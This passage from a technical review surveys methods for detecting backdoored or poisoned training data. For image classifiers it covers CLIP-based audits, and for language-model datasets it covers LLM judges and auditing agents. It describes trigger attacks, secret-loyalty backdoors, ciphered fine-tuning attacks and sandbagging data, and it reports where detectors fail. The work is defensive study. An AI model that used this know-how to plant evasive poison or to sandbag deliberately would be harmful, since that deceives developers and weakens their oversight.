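BDetCLIP doesn't train on labelled poisoned images, but it does fit its threshold to a small set of images known to be clean, using the lowest value of Ω among them. This guarantees that none of those images would be flagged, but the AUROC doesn't show how many triggered images such a strict threshold would catch. The method also wouldn't transfer directly to a dataset that nobody has trained on. A clean CLIP hasn't learned the attacker's trigger, so there is no reason to expect its vectors for the poisoned images to be insensitive to the text.

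### An outside check on a deployed classifier

*From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, which checks a suspect classifier's predictions using a separate vision-language model. PRISM comes from the group behind CGD, but it screens inputs during deployment and needs no training data. For each image, the classifier predicts a class ŷ. The frozen vision-language model, CLIP in the main tests, then scores all the classes, and PRISM checks whether those scores support ŷ.

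Each class score S combines two similarities with equal weight. One compares the image with the phrase for the class. The other compares it with a prototype, which is the average vector of the images that PRISM has already accepted for that class. PRISM then computes a margin:

Δ = exp(S_ŷ − max S_i), with the maximum over all classes i other than ŷ.

The margin is above 1 if the vision-language model favours the classifier's answer over every alternative, and below 1 if it favours another class. PRISM accepts the answer if the margin exceeds a threshold for that class, and otherwise substitutes the vision-language model's own answer. The threshold for class k is

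T_k = μ_k + [ζ + (γ_k/6)(ζ² − 1)]·σ_k,

where μ_k is the mean of the margins accepted so far, σ_k their standard deviation and γ_k their skewness, a measure of asymmetry. With the default ζ = −2 and no skewness, the threshold is two standard deviations below the mean. If the margins have a long tail of low values, with a skewness of −1, it moves down to 2.5 standard deviations below.

Suppose the accepted margins for "ship" have a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02, with no skewness. The threshold is then 1.01, so PRISM rejects an image with a margin of 0.98. For a class that CLIP often confuses with another, the mean might be 0.99 and the threshold 0.95, so PRISM would accept an image with the same margin. Only accepted images update the prototypes and thresholds, which makes it harder for a stream of attacks to shift them.

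PRISM uses no labelled examples of poison and never changes the vision-language model's weights, but it does fit its prototypes and thresholds to unlabelled inputs.

On CIFAR-10, PRISM reduced the average ASR of the same eleven attacks from 96.4% to 0.8%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 92.0% to 93.2%. Averaging the outputs of CLIP and the classifier left an ASR of 75.7%, presumably because the poisoned classifier is so confident on images containing its trigger. With PRISM, the clean-label attacks had an ASR of at most 2.2%.

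PRISM doesn't show that CLIP can find clean-label poison in a dataset, because it uses evidence that an auditor of the training data would lack. In the training set, the poisoned sample is an airplane labeled "airplane", so there is no mismatch to detect. The mismatch appears only when the attacker puts the trigger on a frog and the trained classifier outputs "airplane".

### Specialised images and uneven margins

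Xu and colleagues designed PRISM to compensate for two weaknesses of general vision-language models. The first is poor performance on specialised images. CLIP correctly classified only 25.1% of the German traffic signs in the GTSRB dataset, while the poisoned classifiers averaged 98.0% on signs without triggers. Relying on CLIP alone would have stopped almost every attack, but the system would have been too inaccurate to use.

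In tests, CGD was less effective when its reference model classified the images poorly. On SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits, CLIP's accuracy was 13.4%, barely better than guessing among ten classes, and one attack still had an ASR of 100% after CGD. Switching to a version of CLIP trained on different data, which had an accuracy of 38.8% on the digits, cut the ASR to 2.6%. On a two-class set of medical images, Xu and colleagues replaced the standard CLIP with one trained on medical literature. Accuracy rose from 52.3% to 62.7%, and the ASR fell from 69.5% to 6.1%.

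CGD needs surprisingly little accuracy from CLIP. When the researchers added noise to CLIP's output until it classified only 7.5% of Tiny ImageNet correctly, CGD still held the ASR to 5% or less. But with 200 classes, 7.5% is fifteen times the chance rate, whereas 13.4% on ten digits is close to chance. To reject a wrong label, CLIP only needs to score it lower than usual, and a model that confuses similar classes can often do that.

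PRISM did better on the digits, with an ASR of at most 1.8% for three attacks, even though it used a CLIP with the same 13.4% accuracy. This is probably because its prototypes let it check whether an image resembles others that the classifier has put in the same class, even when the phrases carry little information. It then relies more on similarity between images than between image and text. On GTSRB, removing the prototypes lowered accuracy under attacks with fixed triggers from 94.4% to 86.1%. Turning off all updating from the input stream raised the ASR for those attacks from 1.3% to 32.9%.

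The margin between right and wrong answers also varies from sample to sample, so a fixed cut-off either rejects too many ordinary images or misses attacks. CGD uses ranks instead of a cut-off, but this means it marks a fixed share of every dataset. PRISM estimates what is normal for each class. Without its correction for skewness, the best ζ was about −2 on CIFAR-10 but −3 on GTSRB, and a developer would have to test known attacks first to find it. With the correction, −2 worked best on all four datasets tested.

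| Dataset | CLIP's own accuracy | PRISM, TPR | PRISM, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 99.5% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.3% | 99.1% | 10.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 57.8% | 98.0% | 13.8% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 43.6% | 88.7% | 3.7% |
| GTSRB | 25.1% | 96.3% | 6.8% |

Unusually, the TPR is computed only over triggered images that fooled the classifier, and the FPR only over clean images that it classified correctly. One attack, with a TPR of 10.0%, accounts for the low average on MNIST. The reported ASR for that attack is 0.0%, which is hard to reconcile with so many misses, so the 10.0% may be a misprint for 100%.

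If the margins follow a normal curve, a threshold two standard deviations below the mean should reject about 2.5% of ordinary images. PRISM rejected more than that on every dataset, possibly because it learns only from the images it accepts. This removes the lowest margins from its statistics, which makes the normal range look narrower than it is and raises the threshold. A false positive does little harm in PRISM when CLIP's substitute answer is also correct, but a data filter with the same false positive rate would discard good training images.

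### What training on known triggers adds

The alternative is to train CLIP's text prompts to detect triggers. The detector in the 2024 paper *Proactive Adversarial Defense* keeps both encoders frozen and compares each picture with two texts, one ending in "clean" and the other in "backdoored". Three learned vectors come before that word. They start as the vectors for "a photo of", and training adjusts them until the two texts separate clean pictures from poisoned ones. The researchers trained on five kinds of trigger and tested on a sixth, repeating this until each kind had been the test case once.

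Average accuracy on the unseen triggers was 86.2% on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Guessing would have scored 50%, since half of the test images were clean. The same CLIP with the ordinary words "a photo of" averaged 52.4% on CIFAR-10 and 64.2% on GTSRB, so training added about 34 and 22 percentage points, respectively. A ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained from scratch on the same task averaged only 61.5% and 64.0%, so CLIP's general knowledge mattered too.

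This is the fairest available measure of the effect of task training, since only the three vectors changed, but it is a poor basis for ranking prompt-tuned detectors against CGD or PRISM. The untrained CLIP had to decide from the picture alone whether it was "backdoored". Few web captions are likely to use that word for a photograph with a small square in the corner. CGD compares the picture with its label, which is much closer to what CLIP learned to do, and its zero-shot half can find wrong labels without recognising any trigger. A prompt-tuned detector ignores the label, so it could find clean-label poison if the trigger is visible to CLIP, but it cannot detect a clean-image backdoor, which leaves the images unchanged.

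The published measures also differ, so an accuracy of 86% on a half-poisoned test set, an AUROC of 0.96 and an ASR below 1% after repair can't be compared directly. The six triggers came from three attack families with two variants each, so training always included a trigger related to the "unseen" one in the test. Even so, accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 96.1% for a watermark to 58.9% for a few altered pixels, which probably change CLIP's summary of the whole picture too little to be detected reliably. Training on CIFAR-10 and testing on GTSRB lowered average accuracy to 73.5%.

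A more flexible version did not solve this. In *Prompt-Conditioned Vision-Language Models for Detecting Unseen Backdoor Images*, Stein, Mahyari and colleagues added a small network that shifts the learned vectors according to each picture, and used a version of CLIP that divides pictures into smaller patches. Average accuracy rose to 88.8% on CIFAR-10 but fell to 79.2% on GTSRB, and altered pixels remained the hardest trigger on both. Training helps CLIP recognise visible patterns that resemble known ones, but for a developer worried mainly about wrong labels, it adds little beyond comparing each picture with its label.

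### When CLIP itself is poisoned

Checking image-text similarity assumes that the reference model is clean, which is hard to verify for a model trained on hundreds of millions of web pages. In Niu and colleagues' experiments, altering just 1,500 of 500,000 image-text pairs was enough to give CLIP a backdoor with an attack success rate of around 97% or higher in most cases, and the model's behaviour on ordinary images did not reveal it.

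The audit can still work when the reference model has a backdoor. CGD and PRISM were both tested on CIFAR-10 with CLIP models that were themselves backdoored, and the trigger in the suspect data was a simple patch.

| Backdoor in CLIP | ASR after CGD | ASR after PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Different trigger | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Same trigger, different target class | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Same trigger, same target class | 0.1% | 100% |

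The check still works with a backdoored CLIP if CLIP's backdoor targets a different class from the suspect classifier's, because CLIP's output then differs from the label or prediction. PRISM fails completely when both backdoors target the same class. CGD still worked because the suspect classifier's own score revealed the patch. But for triggers that vary from image to image, using that score alone had left an attack success rate of 57.7%, so CGD would probably fail too if CLIP shared one of those backdoors.

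Xu and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to compromise two independent supply chains to arrange such an agreement. This is reassuring when the classifier's data come from a private source, but less so when they come from the web, because an attacker could plant the same poisoned images on public pages and reach both training sets without breaking into either.

When the reference model shares the classifier's backdoor, one proposed remedy is a chain of audits. In one experiment, a classifier of medical tissue images had the same backdoor as QuiltNet, a vision-language model specialised in such images. With QuiltNet as the reference model, the attack success rate (ASR) was 98.4%. Using an ordinary clean CLIP instead reduced the ASR to 3.5%, but accuracy fell from 98.7% to 87.9%. When CLIP first screened QuiltNet's answers and QuiltNet then screened the classifier's, the ASR was 4.5%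 and accuracy was 95.8%. The chain recovers most of the lost accuracy, but it still has to start with a model that does not share the backdoor.

Auditors can also compare a suspect CLIP model with a segmentation model, which divides an image into objects. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes training CLIP from scratch on data with 1,500 poisoned samples, some of which paired a coloured patch with the word "umbrella". The segmentation model then isolates regions of each image, and the poisoned CLIP lists the objects it recognises in them. If CLIP lists an umbrella that is not among the segmented objects, the patch is the likely cause.

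BDetCLIP does not need a second image model, but it depends on the backdoor leaving the expected side effect. Against BadCLIP, an attack designed specifically for CLIP, its AUROC was only 0.694. It rose to 0.909 after the researchers applied a separate repair method to the model, even though the attack still succeeded 90.2% of the time. Inspecting the encoders can also miss backdoors. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) describes some that sit entirely in learned prompts and leave both encoders intact. A developer who downloads a prompt-tuned detector therefore has to trust whoever trained the prompts, even if the underlying CLIP model is clean.

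## Can a language model find poisoned text by reading the training data?

An auditor can check an image classifier's training sample by comparing the picture with its label. A text sample for an assistant usually pairs a request with a response, but checking whether they fit each other is much less useful, because a response that explains how to carry out a harmful request fits the request perfectly. The auditor has to judge whether a model should learn from the response, which is a vaguer question and depends more on what the auditor knows about the attack.

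### From odd words to odd responses

Researchers used language models to find poisoned text before those models could reliably follow instructions. The best-known early method, ONION, looks for inserted trigger words by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text badly. For a text of n words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | earlier words)),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word before seeing it. As *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) describes the method, ONION first computes the perplexity p₀ of the whole sentence. It then removes each word in turn, computes the perplexity pᵢ of what is left, and gives word i the suspicion score

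fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ.

Suppose the sentence "The acting was cf superb" has a perplexity of 600. Removing "cf" might lower the perplexity to 80, which gives "cf" a score of 520. Removing "superb" might lower it only to 550, for a score of 50. ONION would therefore flag "cf" as the likely trigger.

ONION was designed for the inputs of a model already in use, but its calculation works on any text. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) used it to score whole samples with the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. The language model needs no examples of poison and no information about the trigger. But ONION can only find words that fit badly. If the trigger is an ordinary sentence, removing one word from it will rarely make the text more fluent. Perplexity is also a poor measure of whether the advice in a fluent response is harmful, so the auditor has to judge that from the response's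 meaning.

### How to put the question

The simplest protocol shows an LLM judge one sample at a time and asks for a rating. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, rate how concerning each conversation was as training data, from 1 ("completely fine") to 5 ("very concerning"), and briefly explain each rating. The prompt did not mention backdoors, triggers or any particular subject. Because the judge sees each conversation separately, it cannot use repetition across the dataset as evidence.

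*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used a protocol that can exploit such repetition. GPT-5.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, first reads 1,000 samples and lists suspicious themes. It then goes through the dataset and removes samples that match any of them. This only works if the attack shows up in the first 1,000 samples. If 1% of a large dataset is poisoned, about ten of those samples will be poisoned. If 0.01% is poisoned, the chance that even one will be is about 10%, and a single odd sample may not look like a theme.

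Draganov and colleagues also tested attack-informed judges, which receive a full description of the attack instead of listing themes. The description covers how the attack works, its aim, and which model wrote the samples, and it includes some examples in which the aim is obvious. Developers will seldom have this much information about an attack on their own data. The protocol is mainly useful as a generous test, because a judge that fails with this information is unlikely to succeed without it.

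An auditing agent can choose what to read. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, gave GPT-5 five tools for examining a dataset of 1,000 rows. The model could draw random rows, read the whole dataset, search for a piece of text, count the rows containing a term, and look up length statistics. It typically sampled 100 to 200 rows, then wrote a report of at most 200 words with a verdict, a list of problematic behaviours and an estimate of how many rows showed each one.

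The agent was also instructed to look for backdoors. If it suspected that a cue in the user's message triggered bad behaviour, it had to use the search tools to check that the cue regularly appeared with that behaviour and was missing from normal rows. A judge that rates samples separately cannot make this check. But the agent first has to come across something suspicious. If 10 of the 1,000 rows are poisoned, a random sample of 150 will include at least one of them about 80% of the time. If only one row is poisoned, the chance is 15%. Some agents can also query the trained model. One such agent, in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), reported the trigger string it had found in the data.

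### Recognisable poison

Draganov and colleagues tested their judges on several known kinds of poison. They compared most of the results with a much simpler filter, which flags samples containing words that are far more common in the training data than in a reference dataset.

| Dataset | Judge | Judge, TPR / FPR | Word count, TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted trigger word | GPT-5.1-mini, uninformed | 100% / 6.0% | 100% / 0.0% |
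| Clean dataset | GPT-5.1-mini, uninformed | – / 7.8% | – / 3.6% |
| Hitler persona | GPT-5.1-mini, attack-informed | 100% / 0.07% | 100% / 0% |
| Israeli dishes | GPT-5.1-mini, attack-informed | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Two datasets with hidden codes | GPT-5, attack-informed | 100% / 0% | not reported |

The trigger in the first dataset was the made-up word "BadMagick". The uninformed judge caught every sample that contained it, but so did the word count, which had no false positives and needs almost no compute. Counting is well suited to finding a made-up word that recurs. The result shows that a language model can notice this kind of poison, but it gives no reason to use one instead of a word count.

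According to Draganov and colleagues, the judge's 6.0% false-positive rate came from samples that lacked the trigger but were misaligned anyway. Like VDC, the judge flagged whatever looked bad, whether or not an attacker was responsible, so its flags are weak evidence of an attack. The 7.8% false-positive rate on the clean dataset is harder to justify. At that rate, filtering a dataset of 52,000 samples, the size of the public instruction set that Draganov and colleagues used, would remove about 4,000 unpoisoned samples.

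The datasets on Hitler and Israeli dishes come from research on how models generalise. Their samples can look harmless one by one, but a model trained on enough of them learns a broader behaviour. Training on facts about Hitler, for example, can lead a model to adopt Hitler's persona. The dataset on dishes is the best evidence in the table for using a language model, because the judge caught every poisoned sample and the word count caught none. However, the judge had a description of the attack, and Draganov and colleagues report no result for an uninformed judge on this dataset. A reader has little reason to suspect a sample about food, so a judge without the description might well have missed it.

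This also makes it risky to compare rows of the table. The uninformed judge had a false positive rate of 6.0%, compared with 0.07% or less for the informed judges, but they worked on different datasets with different attacks. A precise description probably reduces false alarms, since the judge can ignore everything else that looks bad, but these experiments don't isolate that effect.

Each hidden-code dataset mixed 1,035 ordinary multiple-choice answers with 1,035 answers whose form carried a secret message. GPT-5 received the codebook and a description of the attack, and it separated the two groups perfectly. Having the codebook made the task closer to decoding than to detection, but the result shows that a strong judge can apply a detailed description to about two thousand samples without a mistake.

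### A monitor with no description of the attack

Lamerton and Roger's experiment is closer to what a developer could do in practice. They trained models to have a hidden loyalty to a particular politician. In the poisoned conversations, a user with extreme views wanted to help the politician, and the assistant encouraged the user towards violence or sabotage. The researchers mixed these conversations with ordinary ones from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. They drew 100 random transcripts from each mix, had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate them, and checked how many of those rated 5 out of 5 were poisoned.

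| Poisoned share of the mix | Transcripts rated 5/5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Haiku clearly did better than chance. Picking transcripts at random would give a precision equal to the poisoned share, and Haiku's precision was about six times that in the first mix and about ten times in the other two. But the counts are tiny, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 36% to 92% for the first mix and from about 6% to 79% for the last.

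Precision fell as the poison became rarer because there were fewer poisoned transcripts to find, while the number of false positives stayed the same. In every mix, Haiku gave the top rating to exactly two ordinary transcripts, a false positive rate of about 2%. The drop in precision therefore doesn't mean that Haiku became worse at recognising poison.

Lamerton and Roger don't report the true positive rate, but we can estimate it roughly from the table. A random 100 transcripts should contain about 12 poisoned ones in the first mix, 6 in the second and 3 in the third. Haiku gave its top rating to 5, 3 and 1 of them, so it probably caught between a third and a half. Some of the misses may be reasonable. To keep the loyalty narrow, the researchers also wrote conversations in which the assistant refuses. If these counted as poisoned, a low rating for them would be correct.

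*Detecting Backdoor-Poisoned Training Samples with Zero-Shot Language-Model Auditors* argues that one flagged sample is enough to start an investigation. This is fair for a check of 100 transcripts, where somebody can read all three flagged ones in a few minutes. Investigating every flag becomes harder as the check grows, because at the same false-alarm rate of about 2%, 100,000 transcripts would produce about 2,000 false alarms.

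Haiku's task was also easier than the lack of a description suggests, because encouraging political violence is alarming in any training conversation. Haiku could give a transcript a top rating without identifying the politician, the conditions that activate the loyalty, or even that there was a backdoor. A developer could use the top ratings to find the right transcripts, but would still have to work out that they belonged together and what they had in common.

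### Predicting what a dataset will teach

A developer may care more about how the trained model will behave than about individual samples. *Alignment Forecasting* tests whether a language model can predict this behaviour from the training data. It covers misaligned behaviour in general, not only backdoors, and Chen and colleagues built none of its datasets around a trigger. It is still relevant because it measures how much an auditor can learn from reading a dataset.

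Each question in the benchmark specifies a model, a dataset and a type of failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the failure more common. The benchmark has more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure. Ten of the datasets teach one bad behaviour each, subtly enough that GPT-5 did not flag the examples when acting as a safety monitor. Six contain only verified factual answers. The other 16 come from two real collections of training data, and ten of those 16 have bad examples mixed in.

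To establish the ground truth, the researchers fine-tuned the models and tested them before and after. For each type of failure, they gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option, and sampled 20 answers per question. They counted a failure as emerging only if the increase in misaligned answers was statistically significant and larger than the change that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

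The 426 test questions used the five most capable models and datasets that had played no part in fitting any forecaster. The failure emerged in 22% of cases. Chen and colleagues prompted 17 frontier models with 100 rows of the dataset, a definition of the failure, some of the multiple-choice questions, and the target model's rate of misaligned answers before training. Their AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.653, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. AUROC here measures how well the models separated cases where the failure emerged from cases where it did not, rather than poisoned samples from clean ones. On a balanced test set, where the failure emerged in half the cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. Chen and colleagues also varied the number of rows from 50 to 350 for two of the models, and both did best with 100.

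Frontier models may be better at recognising harmful samples than these figures suggest. A forecaster could describe everything wrong with a dataset and still fail to predict whether a particular model would learn a particular behaviour from it. It also had to predict whether the effect would exceed a threshold, given the rule for calculating that threshold but not its value.

### What the reading contributes

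Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the problem up. After GPT-5 has written its report on the dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the report and some of the rows, and rates from 0 to 100 how coherently the data push a model towards the failure in question. The average of five such ratings is γ. The highest γ across all types of failure is B, which measures the dataset's strongest bad tendency of any kind. Two further numbers need no reading: α is how often this type of failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs, and b is the target model's rate of misaligned answers before training. A logistic regression turns these four numbers into a probability:

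P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b.

The formula uses standardised values, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. If all four values are average, P is about 12%. If the report makes the dataset look worse, so that γ and B are both one standard deviation above average, P rises to 48%. If both are one standard deviation below average, P falls to 2%. The negative weight on γ has no practical meaning, because γ and B are almost perfectly correlated and leaving γ out gives equally good forecasts.

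This system reached an AUROC of 0.801 and was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced test. GPT-5 and Gemini did the reading zero-shot, from instructions alone, but the system as a whole is not zero-shot because the researchers fitted the regression to 2,336 cases with known outcomes.

When Chen and colleagues removed that part, γ and B, to measure its value, the AUROC fell from 0.797 to 0.736 (the full system scores slightly lower here because the researchers fitted both versions to less data). A forecaster with no access to the dataset therefore scores higher than every frontier model that was prompted with 100 rows of it. Information about which failures are common helps a lot when the questions cover 16 types of failure.

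However, α does not help a developer choose between datasets, because it is the same for all of them. In comparisons between cases with the same type of failure, α alone had an AUROC of exactly 0.500. Adding b raised this to 0.700, and adding the two ratings based on reading raised it to 0.792. Reading is therefore more useful for deciding which dataset is dangerous than the overall figures suggest.

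When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four numbers in its prompt, its AUROC was 0.785, nearly as high as the full system's, so the fitted formula was not the main reason for the improvement in ranking. The model's probabilities were less accurate than the full system's, however. Frontier models seem able to combine this evidence once they have it, but they do much worse when they have to extract it from raw rows and make the forecast in a single step.

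The search for triggers remains untested. In the published example report, GPT-5 audited a dataset of sycophantic business advice, estimated that 98–100% of the rows endorsed whatever the user believed, and found no trigger. The report describes the dataset well, but nearly every row has the same fault, so the example doesn't show whether GPT-5 could find a backdoor that affects only a few rows in a thousand.

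### From a bad dataset to the bad rows

A developer who is warned about a dataset still needs to know which rows to delete, so Chen and colleagues tested whether the forecaster's findings could help an LLM judge that checks individual rows. They mixed 500 harmless answers with 250 rows of sycophantic business advice and 250 rows of sandbagging, in which the assistant plays down its ability and gives deliberately weak help with code. The judge then flagged rows with or without the findings in its prompt.

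The researchers report F1, which combines precision and TPR into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR).

| What the judge received | F1 | Sandbagging rows caught |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 0.66 | 2% |
| Neutral prompt, without examples of bad traits | 0.68 | 9% |
| Standard prompt with the forecaster's findings | 0.75 | 21% |

The middling F1 of 0.66 combines an excellent result on sycophancy with a terrible one on sandbagging. A judge that caught all of the sycophancy and none of the sandbagging, and flagged no harmless rows, would score 0.67. This judge caught only 2% of the sandbagging, so it must have caught about 95% or more of the sycophancy to reach 0.66.

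Part of the problem was the standard prompt, which listed warning signs such as overconfidence and flattery that describe sycophancy well but sandbagging badly. Removing them helped a little, and adding the forecaster's findings helped more. Compared with the neutral prompt, the findings roughly doubled the share of sandbagging rows caught but raised F1 only from 0.68 to 0.75, although Chen and colleagues say both measures roughly doubled. Even the best version of the prompt missed about four in five sandbagging rows.

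An auditor can see sycophancy in the words of a response, but recognizing sandbagging requires a comparison with the better answer the assistant could have given, which is not in the data. A short, basic reply to a coding question might be sandbagging, or it might be all the user needed. It becomes suspicious when 250 replies are all equally basic, which is probably why information about the whole dataset helped.

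The researchers also tried their filter on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public training set, that had passed OpenAI's content moderation. The filter repeatedly forecasts failures and deletes rows until no type of failure looks unusually likely. It removed 244 rows, while a judge without the forecaster's findings removed 109. Nobody knows which UltraChat rows are harmful, so the researchers couldn't calculate true or false positive rates. Instead, they fine-tuned models on the remaining rows and measured the average increase in misaligned answers. For comparison, they also deleted 244 rows at random.

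| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | 244 random rows deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 points | 0.92 points | 4.08 points |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 points | 1.04 points | 1.71 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 points | 1.17 points | 0.73 points |

Filtering always worked better than leaving the data alone, but on GPT-4.1 random deletion worked better than filtering. Most of the effects were very small, as expected for a dataset that contained little misalignment. Tests with Petri, an automated tool that checks for worrying behaviour in long conversations with a model, showed no clear difference between GPT-4.1 trained on the filtered data and GPT-4.1 trained on all of it.

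The filter was more useful in another test, where 100 of the 1,000 rows were known to contain sycophantic business advice. Filtering reduced the increase in misaligned answers by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and 59% on Nemotron. A developer who suspects that a dataset contains bad advice has some reason to try this kind of filtering, but the UltraChat results are too weak to recommend it routinely for data that look clean.

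### When each sample is a good answer

Clean-label poison is even harder to detect than sandbagging, because the response need not be weak. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested an LLM judge on a mixture with about 2% poison. It caught only 4.1% of the poisoned samples, and its precision of 1.7% was no better than random flagging. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, likewise found that neither perplexity filters nor LLM judges were an adequate defence against subtly biased text and code.

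Poisoned code can do exactly what the user asked and still contain a security flaw. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) notes that this kind of poison is harder to distinguish from clean samples when it has no trigger, and describes detection as an open challenge. A judge that is good at reviewing code could flag the sample for its flaw, but programmers often write insecure code by accident, so the flaw would not show that anyone had planted it.

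A language-model judge can most easily find poisoned samples that a careful reader would object to after seeing just one, because it contains a nonsense word or encourages violence. The judge needs no information about the attack to find these, though counting words takes less compute when the poison is a nonsense word. Poison is harder to find when the evidence lies in a pattern across samples or in a comparison with a better answer. The judge then needs a report on the whole dataset or a description of the attack. The dataset on Israeli dishes shows how effective a description can be when the samples match something specific in it. But a description can't supply evidence that the text lacks. Draganov and colleagues' judges caught less than 6% of the samples in the attack that *Phantom Transfer* introduces, even with a description of it.

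## Does access to the trained model improve an audit of its data?

A poisoned sample can look harmless, but it still has to change the model that trains on it. An auditor that can query the trained model can therefore test any suspicions it forms from the data. Sarah Egler, John Schulman and Nicholas Carlini built such an agent in 2025 and tried it with nine sets of tools. Their paper, *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, compares reading the data alone with reading it and querying the model.

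### An agent with the data and both models

In this setting, a company lets customers fine-tune its models online. A customer uploads a dataset, and the company trains a model on it for the customer to use. Some customers may upload innocent-looking data to get a model that answers harmful requests. Before the company releases the fine-tuned model, the agent can examine the dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model.

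The agent is Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, with no training for the task. The researchers prompted it to investigate the fine-tuning job as a safety auditor and support its verdict with evidence. They kept the prompt general, with no hints about particular attacks, and gave the agent up to six tools.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Data viewer | Gives the number of rows and shows one chosen row at a time |
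| Summariser | Has Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, read every row in blocks of 100, copy out suspicious ones and write an overall summary |
| Model queries | Sends the same prompt to the original and the fine-tuned model and returns both answers |
| Benchmark | Puts the 330 harmful requests of a test called HEx-PHI to a model and reports how many it answers harmfully |
| Tailored benchmark | Runs the same test, but lets the agent change the instructions, add a suspected trigger to each request or decode the answers |
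| Python | Runs code that the agent writes, for example to encode or decode a message |

The agent can use its tools in any order and any number of times. It then gives a risk score from 0 to 10, where 0 to 2 means minimal risk and 9 or 10 means critical risk. The company chooses a cut-off and treats any job that scores at or above it as an attack. With only the data viewer and model queries, an average audit takes about 24 turns and costs about $1, while the fine-tuning jobs in the study cost $120 on average.

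Under this prompt, the auditor rates how dangerous the fine-tuned model is, which is slightly different from judging whether somebody poisoned its data. Benign data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. A high score for such a model would be correct under the prompt but would count as a false positive in the experiment.

### How an audit works

One of the test datasets contains 12,000 coding examples. In about half of them, the request begins with the same odd marker and the response is insecure code.

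The agent checks the number of rows and reads some of them. It notices the marker and suspects that it switches off the model's safety training. The rows contain only code, so the agent can't tell from them how the model will behave on other requests. It therefore runs the tailored benchmark twice on the fine-tuned model, once with the marker in front of each request and once without it. In the published report on this dataset, the model answered 40.33% of the harmful requests with the marker and 6.33% without it, which was close to the original model's rate. The agent named the exact marker as the trigger and gave the job a score of 9.

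Egler and colleagues published excerpts from one final report for each attack, most of which include a similar comparison.

| Attack | Harmful answers with the trigger | Without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient persona (AOA) | 84.00% | 10.00% | 9 |
| Fixed instruction before each request (NOICE) | 31.33% | 0.67% | 9 |
| Insecure code with a marker | 40.33% | 6.33% | 9 |
| Letter-substitution cipher (Walnut53) | 48.67% | not given | 9 |
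| Cipher hidden in verse (EndSpeak) | 34.67% | 14.33% | 9 |
| AOA examples as 1% of a clean dataset | 51.00% | 2.33% | 9 |
| Insecure code without a marker | no trigger | 11% | 8 |
| Number sequences from a misaligned model | no trigger | 4.33% | 6 |

An ordinary safety test uses no trigger, so its results would resemble the middle column, where most of the figures are low. The agent could get the higher figures only because it had learned from the data what to add to the requests. Checking each row for harmful content would not have worked either. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets, and in the dataset with 1% poison it flagged only clean rows.

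### What each set of tools achieved

The researchers tested the agent on eight attacks and five benign fine-tuning jobs. The benign datasets were two ordinary instruction sets (Alpaca and HelpSteer), protein sequences linked to diseases, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The agent audited every job 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of attacks and 100 of benign jobs per set.

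The measures here apply to whole audits instead of samples. The TPR is the share of the 160 attack audits that reached the cut-off, and the FPR is the share of the 100 benign audits that did.

| Tools | TPR at 0% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model queries | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Data viewer | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
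| Data and queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, queries, benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Data, queries, tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Data, queries, summariser | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Data, queries, tailored benchmark, summariser | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All six kinds of access, including Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

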